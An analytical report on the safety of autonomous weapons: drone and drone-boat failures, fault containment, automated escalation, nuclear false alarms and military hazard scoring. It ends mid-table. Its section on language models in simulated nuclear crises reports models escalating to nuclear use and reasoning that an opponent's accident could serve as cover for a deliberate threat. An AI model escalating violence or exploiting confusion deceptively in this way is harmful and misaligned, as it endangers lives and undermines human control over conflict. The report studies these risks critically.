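Ukraine reportedly went further in mid-2024, when it sent ten quadcopters to the front near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. The test became public in June 2026, after the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described it to *New Scientist* at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said people chose the area and switched on the autonomous mode. The drones then cut their links to the operators, who could no longer see video or call them off, and searched for targets and attacked them without anyone's approval.

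Ukrainian forces later sent piloted drones to inspect the area. According to Tom's Hardware, they concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The evidence for this is thin. It comes mainly from Kokhanovskyy, who sells drone technology and has an interest in making it sound effective. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported earlier that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that will need a human only at the last step. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and its policy prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy's account could therefore embarrass his own government, which makes it somewhat more believable. The test probably happened, but its results are much less certain.

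Even if every detail of this account is correct, an assessor can't calculate an error rate from it. With ten drones and three known targets, most of the drones are unaccounted for. They may have missed, crashed, found nothing or attacked the same truck. Nobody has published how many objects the drones passed over or whether any civilians were nearby. Kokhanovskyy also said that "everything it sees will be killed". If he meant this literally, the software would not have spared any bystanders in the area.

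The accounts call the ten drones a swarm but do not describe them exchanging information, so they may have been ten separate weapons launched together. In that case, the test was an example of shared software without a human check and provides no evidence about group behaviour. One academic who spoke to *New Scientist* inferred that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. That may be why Ukraine did not repeat it, but it may equally have had legal or diplomatic reasons.

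### What went wrong with the drone boats

The evidence from the US Navy's trials of uncrewed boats off California is firmer and includes internal documents and video. The reported failures involved movement and communication, not weapons fire.

The clearest software fault occurred in May 2025, when the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that used Lattice, Anduril's software for directing many vehicles at once. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces in part. Crews towed them ashore through the night and finished at nine the next morning. The number affected is unclear. The Daily Upside reports more than a dozen, while Anduril mentions only "several". The company says it fixed a software fault and testing resumed. Idling may have been the safest response for each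 boat, but a group of drifting boats was a hazard to other vessels. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately.

Other failures came from the radio link. In August 2025, a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, left two dozen Navy boats adrift for almost an hour (Jeans, 2026, *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX*). Better software on the boats might have changed what they did during the outage, but it could not have restored the link. In tests that April, Starlink had struggled because controlling several boats and aerial drones at once required more data than the connection could reliably carry. A trial with one boat would not have revealed this. In its report, the Navy also blamed radios and a network system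 from two other companies.

The public evidence on two further accidents does not show how much the machines and their operators each contributed. On 23 June 2025, an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. The Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" that started the engine. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command. In July, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another, built by a rival company, ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) cites an unnamed source who said both accidents involved software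 failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

Anduril argues that the reported failures of its products are a tiny fraction of thousands of tests, and that trials are the right place for them. Both points are reasonable, but a low failure rate per test does not show how far one fault can spread, because the May and August failures each disabled a whole group of boats. The failures have not kept such vessels out of service. According to SOFX's *U.S. Deploys Uncrewed Drone Boats for Patrols in Iran Conflict, Pentagon Confirms*, the Navy has since sent GARC boats, made by one of the two companies involved in the July collision, to patrol in the Iran conflict. CIMSEC's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) reports that seven companies began testing other uncrewed designs at sea in the summer of 2026.

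### Ways to contain a shared fault

The air base could run two different programs, each on 20 launchers. If each program had a 1 per cent monthly chance of a fault and the faults were independent, the chance that all 40 launchers failed in the same month would drop from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The chance that exactly one group failed, causing 120 wrong launches, would be almost 2 per cent. The average number of wrong launches would still be 2.4 a month, but accidents would be more frequent and usually smaller.

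Varied software is expensive. Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* stresses that AI for drones needs new algorithms, considerable computing power, large amounts of data and long testing. A second program would require much of this again, and crews would have to learn the weaknesses of both. The programs would also have to work together, and the July collision suggests that this isn't easy. If both developers bought the same labelled footage, the army might pay for two programs that share a fault.

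The base could stage updates at lower cost, installing each new version on four launchers and waiting a month before updating the rest. If the new version made all four fire at friendly aircraft, there would be 24 wrong launches instead of 240. But a month without problems would be weak evidence that the update was safe. If the conditions that trigger a fault affect one launcher in 100 each month, four launchers have only a 4 per cent chance of meeting them, against 33 per cent for all 40. Some faults also depend on a place or date that the trial does not include, like the one F-22 pilots encountered at the International Date Line. Meanwhile, the other 36 launchers would keep the old software, which could be dangerous if the enemy had just changed its drones. Anduril favours speed, citing the view that an "85 percent solution" now is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. A commander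 can accept that argument and still start with four launchers, at least when the update does not fix an urgent weakness.

Limiting how many launchers can fire automatically works even against faults that nobody has thought of. With ten active at once, a shared fault would cause 60 wrong launches in 30 seconds. The limit would also reduce the base's maximum rate of fire during a real attack from eight interceptors a second to two. To offset this, the base could keep the other 30 launchers ready but require a person to approve each of their launches, which would help only if the crew had time to judge the requests.

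An independent stop mechanism lets the supervisor halt the launchers without using the software or radio link that may have failed. At the air base, this could be a switch on a separate cable that cuts power to the firing circuits. Boats at sea would need a second radio channel, since a stop command sent through Starlink would have failed along with everything else in August 2025. The switch also adds a new common cause of failure, because a faulty or hostile signal could disarm all 40 launchers during a raid. Dividing them into four groups with separate switches would reduce that danger, but the supervisor would need longer to stop them all.

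This base should start with a single switch that halts all the launchers. It prevents 219 more wrong launches than halting them one by one, without slowing the defence when everything is working. Staged updates should come next, because they need discipline more than money. The number of launchers to leave on automatic depends on the size of the raids the base expects. A second program makes sense only if the army can show that the program's developers used different data as well as different code.

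## Anticipating escalation between opposing automated forces

The switch that halts all 40 launchers at the air base has no effect on an enemy's weapons. If the enemy has automated its response too, the interaction between the two systems can start a fight that neither government wanted, even when both work as their designers intended. Specialists call this inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as a step towards a larger war. Assessors can't rule it out by studying only their own side's system.

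### How an exchange grows or dies out

Suppose a neighbouring state keeps an automated missile battery across the border from the fictional air base. The base's software launches two interceptors at every missile or hostile drone it detects. The neighbour's software treats any launch near the border as an attack and fires one missile at the base for each launch. Engineers on both sides would describe their systems as defensive.

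A stray drone crosses the border, and the base launches two interceptors. The neighbour's battery detects two launches and fires two missiles. The base launches four interceptors at those, the battery fires four more missiles, and the salvos keep doubling. If each round takes 20 seconds, the base uses 254 of its 480 interceptors in the first seven salvos and runs out during the eighth, less than three minutes after its first launch.

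Whether such an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side responds to the other:

Multiplier per round = interceptors per missile × missiles per interceptor

Each round is larger than the last if the multiplier is above 1, and the exchange dies out if it is below 1. The table shows the base's seventh salvo, two minutes after the first two interceptors, for four settings of the neighbour's software.

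| Neighbour's reply | Multiplier per round | Interceptors in the seventh salvo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 missile for every 4 launches | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 missile for every 2 launches | 1 | 2 |
| 3 missiles for every 4 launches | 1.5 | 23 |
| 1 missile for every launch | 2 | 128 |

The base's own software is the same in every row, and the neighbour keeps its settings secret, so the base's engineers cannot find out which row applies by testing their software. They can still reduce the multiplier by setting the software to fire one interceptor per missile instead of two. The exchange would then not grow in any row, but more missiles would get through because there would be no second interceptor if the first missed.

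Delays don't change the multiplier, but they determine how many rounds take place before people can intervene. If the neighbour's software waited two minutes before replying, the base's commander could telephone to explain that the interceptors were aimed at a drone. The neighbour's designers would probably resist such a delay, because a battery under real attack might not survive it. But delays in reporting launches are harmful, because the battery keeps replying after the base has stopped.

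A threshold can stop a small incident from spreading. If the neighbour's software ignores groups of fewer than five launches, one stray drone leads to two interceptors and the exchange ends, but three stray drones lead to six interceptors, which is above the threshold, and the exchange doubles as before. Testers who sent one drone at a time would never see this escalation.

The supervisor's halt control also works less well against an opponent than against a fault. After 30 seconds, the base has launched six interceptors and four missiles are heading towards it. Halting the launchers then ends the base's part in the exchange but leaves it with no defence against those four missiles.

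Real forces would not keep to fixed ratios, and commanders could change the settings during a fight if they had time. CNAS (2021) reports that scholars in both China and the United States expect combat to become too fast for people to follow. The Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". CNAS warns that people could then lose control over escalation and find it harder to end a war. Others speak of "flash wars", a term that recalls an accident in the American stock market. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses the term in summarising these concerns.

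### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes. Daly reported in *The Telltale Trade* that about 300 securities traded at "stub quotes", token prices at which nobody expects to do business. Staff of the two American market regulators published their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

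The regulators traced the crash to an asset manager that wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures tied to the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the manager's algorithm sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a rule makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy. That day, much of the volume came from fast trading programs passing the same contracts among themselves, so the algorithm sold faster as real buyers became scarce.

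The selling could feed itself because every contract the algorithm sold added to the trading volume, and the algorithm set its sales each minute at 9% of the previous minute's volume. If each contract changed hands 12 times within a minute, counting the first sale, it would lead to 12 × 0.09 = 1.08 further sales, and the selling would grow. At ten trades per contract, the figure would be 0.9 and the selling would fade. The algorithm's designers could not have known how many times each contract would change hands, because that depended on other people's programs.

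The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Over the same period, all investors reducing their holdings sold a net total of about 80,000, while investors who wanted to hold the contracts bought only about 50,000. At 28 seconds past 2.45, just after the price reached its lowest point of the day, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

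The pause gave other traders a moment to look at the prices and come back as buyers. It did not stop the original seller. The algorithm kept running until 2.51, so it must have sold the other 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, at more than twice its earlier rate, while the price was rising. The pause also had no effect outside its own market. Individual shares ran short of buyers at about the same time, and regulators later introduced separate pauses for them.

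Nobody can impose such a pause on armies because, as Johnson points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, no authority stands above states to enforce fail-safes based on shared rules. The Chicago exchange stopped every trader at the same instant, so stopping put no trader at a disadvantage. A state that halts its launchers cannot be sure the other side will do the same, and missiles already in flight keep going. The traders also wanted the market to survive, whereas an enemy may welcome its opponent's confusion. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but military losses such as a sunk ship cannot be reversed.

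States can agree on some rules before a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under the new agreement, states would share information about military systems that use machine learning. Existing rules fit such systems badly. Some require lookouts at all hours, which an uncrewed vessel doesn't have. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, convened a war game to test new rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft, and that the rules seemed worth adopting even if China did not join. This is plausible because a side that restrains its own responses reduces how much each exchange escalates, whatever the other side does, though it accepts more risk if an apparent attack turns out to be real.

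### RAND's war game

A formula includes only the responses that its author thought of, and war games can reveal others. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a game set in a future East Asia. China dominated the region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance it, and all sides had autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted to know whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make the decisions.

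The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, recounts the game move by move. Japan and the United States held a naval exercise with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic, while China watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down uncrewed ones. The allies judged this unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

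Wong says the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and changed the game from then on. She had thought that robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves supports an explanation that doesn't depend on speed at least as well. People decided to sink the crewed submarine, and they had time to discuss it. The machines contributed in other ways. China's AI made a move that its opponents couldn't interpret, and uncrewed ships and aircraft gave China targets that seemed low-risk to destroy. An assessor who looked only at reaction times would miss both dangers.

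RAND expects escalation to be least likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to attack, as was largely true of the allies in the game. It considers the reverse arrangement, which resembled China's, the most dangerous. However, the allies' caution let China determine when the conflict escalated. RAND also found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, so a commander who replaces crews with machines to avoid deaths may make the first attack more likely.

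Players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A neighbour attacking the air base might hold back half its missiles as an offer to stop, but the base's software would respond to the missiles that arrived and have no way to recognise the offer.

These findings come from one game in one scenario, and RAND calls the work exploratory. Other players might have ignored the destroyer. RAND would have needed to run the same crisis with similar players and ordinary forces to learn how much of the escalation came from automation.

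### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can simulate a crisis many times by using language models, the programs behind chatbots, in place of human players. These models do not control launchers, but an earlier RAND paper noted that an AI could advise people on escalation without being connected to a nuclear one. Johnson regards tools of this kind as fundamentally destabilising because they replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition.

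In an early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), models led invented nations. Most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons, according to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are now obsolete, so the study is mostly of historical interest. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they made different choices when the scenario changed.

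In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced an intention, which it did not have to follow. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

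The models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. They never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear threats and strikes. Adding a deadline raised the share of games in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons from 17 to 100 per cent.

All-out nuclear war broke out three times, and in two of these cases no model had chosen it. GPT-5.2 had picked a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule raised both to the maximum. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. Since opponents could not recognise an accident, some models reasoned that they could exploit one, for example by using the fear it caused as cover for a deliberate threat. This is more useful to a safety assessor than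 the 95 per cent figure because it shows how one side could mistake the other's technical fault for hostile intent.

Jensen and colleagues appear to contradict Payne. They tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

Part of the difference comes from whether the researchers counted games or single choices. Payne's games had two players and lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so each included about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, at least one strike would occur in about 47 per cent of games (1 − 0.98³¹). To reach 95 per cent, the chance per choice would have to be about 9 per cent. The rest probably comes from the set-up, because Payne's models were playing to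 win against an opponent that retaliated.

The answers Jensen and colleagues collected were also unstable. When they put the same crisis question to the same model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect differences in the countries' real policies. Some models recommend a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). That experiment used a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons and launching them always won, so it measured how readily models would pass up a victory more than how they would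 handle a real crisis.

A simulated crisis can't show how likely war is. No player or model faces death, and the designer of the game determines what counts as winning. Real leaders have advisers, allies and sometimes days to think. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with those of the models, and their multiple-choice format left out options such as asking for more information. A military tool with its own instructions and documents may behave differently from the models in either study, and developers have since released stronger models.

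Simulations can show that a particular sequence of events is possible. Wong cites the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them. An armed force that plans to use a decision-support tool could have several groups of officers play the same crisis, half of the groups with the tool and half without, and plant an accident in each game. If the groups with the tool mistook the accident for an attack more often, that would be a good reason not to field the tool.

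### Missiles that shorten and blur warning

States that fear a nuclear attack rely on satellites to detect the heat of a launch and on radars to track the missile afterwards. Hypersonic missiles are harder to track mainly because they can steer for much of their route and fly lower than ballistic missiles, which climb far above the atmosphere. Their speed matters less, since long-range ballistic missiles fly even faster.

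Low flight matters because a radar on the ground cannot detect anything below its horizon. The distance at which an object comes into view is roughly:

Distance = √(2 × Earth's radius × height)

The Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres, so a ground-based radar can first detect an object 500 kilometres up when it is about 2,500 kilometres away, and one 50 kilometres up when it is only about 800 kilometres away. If both travel at 3 kilometres a second, the radar gives about 14 minutes of warning for the higher object and less than four and a half for the lower one. Satellites can detect either launch earlier, so leaders may know for some time that a missile is coming without knowing where it is going.

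Steering adds to that uncertainty. Computers can predict where a ballistic missile will land once radars have tracked it briefly, but a missile that can turn might be heading for a naval base, a capital or a nuclear command post. Many of these missiles are also dual-capable, meaning they can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Russia's Kinzhal is one of them, and radar cannot show which warhead it is carrying. A government that fears losing its own weapons may feel it must use them first.

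Software could combine reports from many sensors faster than people can, which could restore some of the lost time. Johnson accepts that automated warning might in theory be faster and more reliable than today's systems, but he expects more false alarms, because learned software is brittle and nobody can trace how it reaches its results. Developers would also have to train a classifier on simulated attacks, because no country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack. The classifier could then identify an unusual but harmless event as an attack and give it a high percentage, just as a classifier took a light aircraft for a drone.

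A warning program can also strengthen the fears of the people who supply its data. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed a computer program called VRYAN to warn its leaders of an American first strike. According to Johnson, its data was often biased, and its output increased the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. This was also an escalation loop, though much slower than an exchange of missiles.

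### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that none had detected a missile. The alarm lasted about six minutes, during which fighter aircraft took off.

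On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar made American screens show incoming missiles again. Bomber crews started their engines. This time the numbers on the screens kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the sensors had again detected nothing.

The third alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. *Army of None*, Scharre's later book, describes the tension at the time. The Soviet military had shot down a commercial airliner three weeks earlier, and President Reagan had announced a missile defence programme that spring. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches.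 Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the false alarm.

Doubt was reasonable in all three cases, because false alarms had been much more common than attacks. Suppose a system never misses an attack but raises one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 per year. Over 1,000 years, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real. Halving the false alarms with better software would raise that chance only to about 2 per cent. If a crisis increased the yearly chance of attack to 1 in 10, an alarm would be as likely to be real as false. Leaders would then have much better reason to believe an alarm, at a time when a mistake would be hardest to reverse.

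The American officers could check the alarm against the sensors, which had not failed with the computers. Petrov had no such quick check and relied on his idea of what a war would look like. Programmers could turn that idea into a rule, such as treating a report of only five missiles as doubtful, but only if they thought of it in advance. An automated system that combined the same satellites with the same computers would add no independent evidence, however fast it was.

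The check in 1979 also needed time. It took six minutes, and radar might give only four and a half minutes' warning of the low-flying missile. With less time than the check took, leaders would have had to choose between acting on the alarm and waiting to see whether anything exploded.

Three cases do not prove that human doubt is reliable. The officers' doubts were right each time because there was no attack, and nobody knows how they would have responded to a real one. Other officers have followed instructions they should have questioned. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, staff at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California carried out a long-range missile test because it was in their procedures, although the Soviet Union might have mistaken it for an attack.

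Doubting a warning can also mean missing a real attack, which worries some governments more than false alarms do. According to Johnson, China fears that its warning systems would not detect an American strike in time, and has prioritized preventing missed attacks. A more sensitive system normally produces more false alarms, and a country that expects to lose its missiles in the first strike has the least time to check whether an alarm is real.

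### Arguments that AI could steady a crisis

Better sensing could give leaders more time to decide. If satellites tracked a hypersonic missile continuously from launch, the radar horizon would no longer matter much, and leaders would regain most of the lost minutes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that more advanced AI might also help states monitor arms control agreements, and that it might be less prone than people to the emotions and errors that lead to miscalculation. Johnson adds that an adversary who can't predict an automated force may act more cautiously.

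These benefits depend on what the other side can do. Johnson thinks better intelligence would stabilise relations only if both sides had equal access to it, trusted it and had benign intentions. Satellites and software that can follow a missile might also help find the submarines and mobile launchers that another state relies on for retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this would work, because states could defeat the search with countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. Technology that gives one side extra minutes could therefore leave the other side with less time.

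Kunertova argues instead that governments respond to the choice of target, the damage and the casualties, and that the offensive use of AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold. Participants in her workshop ranked possible responses to a mass attack by AI-directed drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, and considered it politically unacceptable for NATO to use a nuclear explosion to disable the drones' electronics.

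RAND's game supports Kunertova on this point, since the mood changed when people died and not when machines began to make decisions. But her participants chose a response to an attack that the scenario described. They did not have to work out whether it was an attack, who had ordered it or whether it was over. Kunertova accepts that speed and opaque software leave more room for misperception and miscalculation. An assessor can accept her claim about thresholds and still worry that an automated exchange would reach one before anybody understood what was happening.

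Her recommendations include agreeing in advance on what would trigger a response and giving commanders authority to act when time is short. These measures would prevent paralysis, but they would also remove a delay, so if both the air base and its neighbour adopted them, more rounds of action and response would take place before either government heard of the first.

### Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

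In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made some form of this commitment, according to Jensen and colleagues. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly also called for human control in a nonbinding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems.

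The agreement between Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not how a leader learns of an attack. Software could detect the missiles, judge that they were nuclear and draw up the possible responses, and a president who then chose one would still comply with the agreement. France, Britain and the United States had gone further in 2022, when they promised human control over actions critical to informing such decisions as well as carrying them out. But that promise doesn't specify how much an official must do. Someone with two minutes and one screen might count as in control, although a time budget would show that they could only accept or reject the software's conclusion.

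Outsiders cannot easily check whether a state keeps its promise of human control. Inspectors can count missiles and aircraft, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count and its abilities are hard to measure. They also doubt that every nuclear power would keep that promise under pressure. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating the decision to retaliate, as a precedent, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Johnson expects the temptation to be greatest for states unsure whether their weapons would survive a first strike, and he names China, North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia, three of which have promised human control.

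The promises still have some value, because officials who want to automate a launch decision would have to break a public commitment, and military planners can cite that commitment when they ask for more warning time or a second source of evidence. But the promises apply only to nuclear weapons. The air base and its neighbour could empty their launchers at each other in three minutes without violating any of them. States are discussing limits on weapons of that kind separately in Geneva.

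## Estimating the probability of failure and testing the estimate

The calculations for the air base have so far either assumed that a fault occurs or used an invented probability, such as 1 per cent a month. Anyone assessing a real weapon has to estimate that probability and then test the estimate. Both are hard for a weapon that has never been used in war, and its software can change before the testing is finished.

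### How the US military scores a hazard

Engineers on American weapons programmes score each hazard under MIL-STD-882, the military's safety standard. The current version, the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), amends a 2012 text. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence purchasing, states that hazards from AI and autonomous weapons go through the same process as any others. A 2024 review found 62 gaps in the standard, according to slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, and the Air Force may write a version F.

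The standard has four levels of severity. A catastrophic accident can cause death or permanent total disability, and a critical one can cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A marginal accident makes someone miss at least a day of work, and a negligible one causes less harm than that. Financial loss and environmental damage can also determine the level.

Engineers then judge how likely the accident is over the life of one item, such as one launcher. Severity and probability together determine the risk level. The numerical ranges below are examples from the standard's appendix.

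| Probability | Range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

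A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that engineers have removed altogether.

The ranges are less scientific than they look. Slides on the previous version, also from NDIA, explain that a committee chose the numbers. The figure of 1 in a million came from the munitions field, where it seemed out of reach. The committee had too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time, so it jumped from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. As a result, one "remote" hazard can be almost a thousand times as likely as another.

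The probability of failure is harder to estimate for software because software does not wear out, and engineers can learn little about one program from the record of another. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* therefore rates software on a separate scale, according to how much control it has.

| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance for anyone to detect a fault and prevent the accident |
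| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or displays a warning that an operator must act on at once |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Gives commands that someone or something else must complete, with independent backups |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety information that operators use in decisions, without requiring them to act to avoid an accident |
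| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information |

Here, whether a system is "autonomous" depends on whether anyone can prevent the accident, which differs from the definition in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A supervisor can halt the air base's software but needs 30 seconds to do so, and by then the first interceptor may have hit a friendly aircraft. Because the supervisor can limit the accident but not prevent it, the software belongs in category 1 rather than category 2.

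The category and the severity determine how much checking the software needs. Engineers must check Category 1 software that could kill someone most thoroughly, analysing its requirements, structure, design and code as well as testing it in depth. Analysing the code achieves much less with a learned classifier, which is a "black box", so engineers have to rely more on testing.

### What a single score hides

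Suppose each of the base's 40 launchers has a 1 in 10,000 chance, over its service life, of developing a fault that makes it fire at friendly aircraft. The accident's severity would be catastrophic and its probability remote, which makes the risk "serious". The rating is the same whether the launchers fail separately or all together, although one faulty launcher would make six wrong launches in 30 seconds and 40 would make 240.

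Scoring the base as a whole makes this worse. If the launchers fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 40 in 10,000, or 1 in 250, which counts as "occasional" and raises the risk to "high". If they all share the fault, the chance stays at 1 in 10,000 and the risk stays at "serious". The shared fault could destroy every friendly aircraft in range, but it gets the lower risk rating because the top level of severity covers any number of deaths from one up. An assessor can correct for this by listing the failure of all 40 launchers as a separate hazard and recording the number of wrong launches next to the score.

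A score also does not show what it was based on. Engineers might call a failure "remote" because it never happened in ten years of flying, or because they could not imagine how it would happen. If the launcher has never fired in heavy rain, the accurate entry for those conditions is "unknown", but the matrix has no row for that. A programme office that must fill in every box will tend to choose a level anyway, and later readers will not know that it was a guess.

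### Why a rare error can cause many false alarms

A manufacturer might report that its software labels just under 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft as hostile. That figure falls in the "remote" range, but it is the chance of an error each time a friendly aircraft passes, whereas the standard uses the probability over the life of the launcher. To calculate the lifetime probability, the assessor also needs to know the exposure, which is how often the software assesses a friendly aircraft.

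Suppose friendly aircraft pass the base 10,000 times a month and hostile ones 20 times. The software labels 1 in 1,000 friendly passes as hostile and detects 95 per cent of hostile passes.

False alarms: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

True alarms: 20 × 0.95 = 19

Share of alarms that are false: 10 ÷ (10 + 19) = 34 per cent

The software correctly identifies 99.9 per cent of friendly aircraft, but about a third of its alarms are false. Patriot crews had the same problem in 2003, when friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. On the standard's scale, an error that happens ten times a month is "frequent", so the risk is "high".

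The share of alarms that are false changes with the enemy's activity, even if the software stays the same. A quiet month with two hostile passes would produce 10 false alarms and about two true ones, so 84 per cent of the alarms would be false. In a month with 200 hostile passes, only 5 per cent would be. A supervisor who learns to doubt the alarms over a quiet winter may therefore be too slow to believe them when an offensive begins.

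Friendly crews care more about the number of false alarms, which is ten in each of the three months. Each false alarm could lead to an attack on one of them. At a small airfield with 100 friendly passes a month, the same software would average one false alarm every ten months. Commanders there might reasonably call it reliable and recommend it to the larger base.

Developers can make the software more cautious about labelling aircraft hostile. If that cut the false-hostile rate to 1 in 10,000, the base would have one false alarm a month. But if it also lowered detection from 95 to 80 per cent, the software would miss four hostile aircraft a month instead of one. Assessing the software therefore requires both rates from the manufacturer.

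### How many trials a claim needs

Testers can check the manufacturer's figure by having friendly aircraft fly past and counting the errors. Suppose they see none. If the true error rate is p and the passes are independent of one another, the chance of n passes without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want enough passes that software with an unacceptable error rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through without a mistake:

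n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 passes. If none of them produces an error, the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Dividing three by the rate gives a quick approximation of the number of passes. The table shows what stricter claims would require at 20 passes a day.

| Claimed error rate | Passes needed with no errors | Time at 20 a day | False alarms the claim still allows |
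|---|---|---|---|
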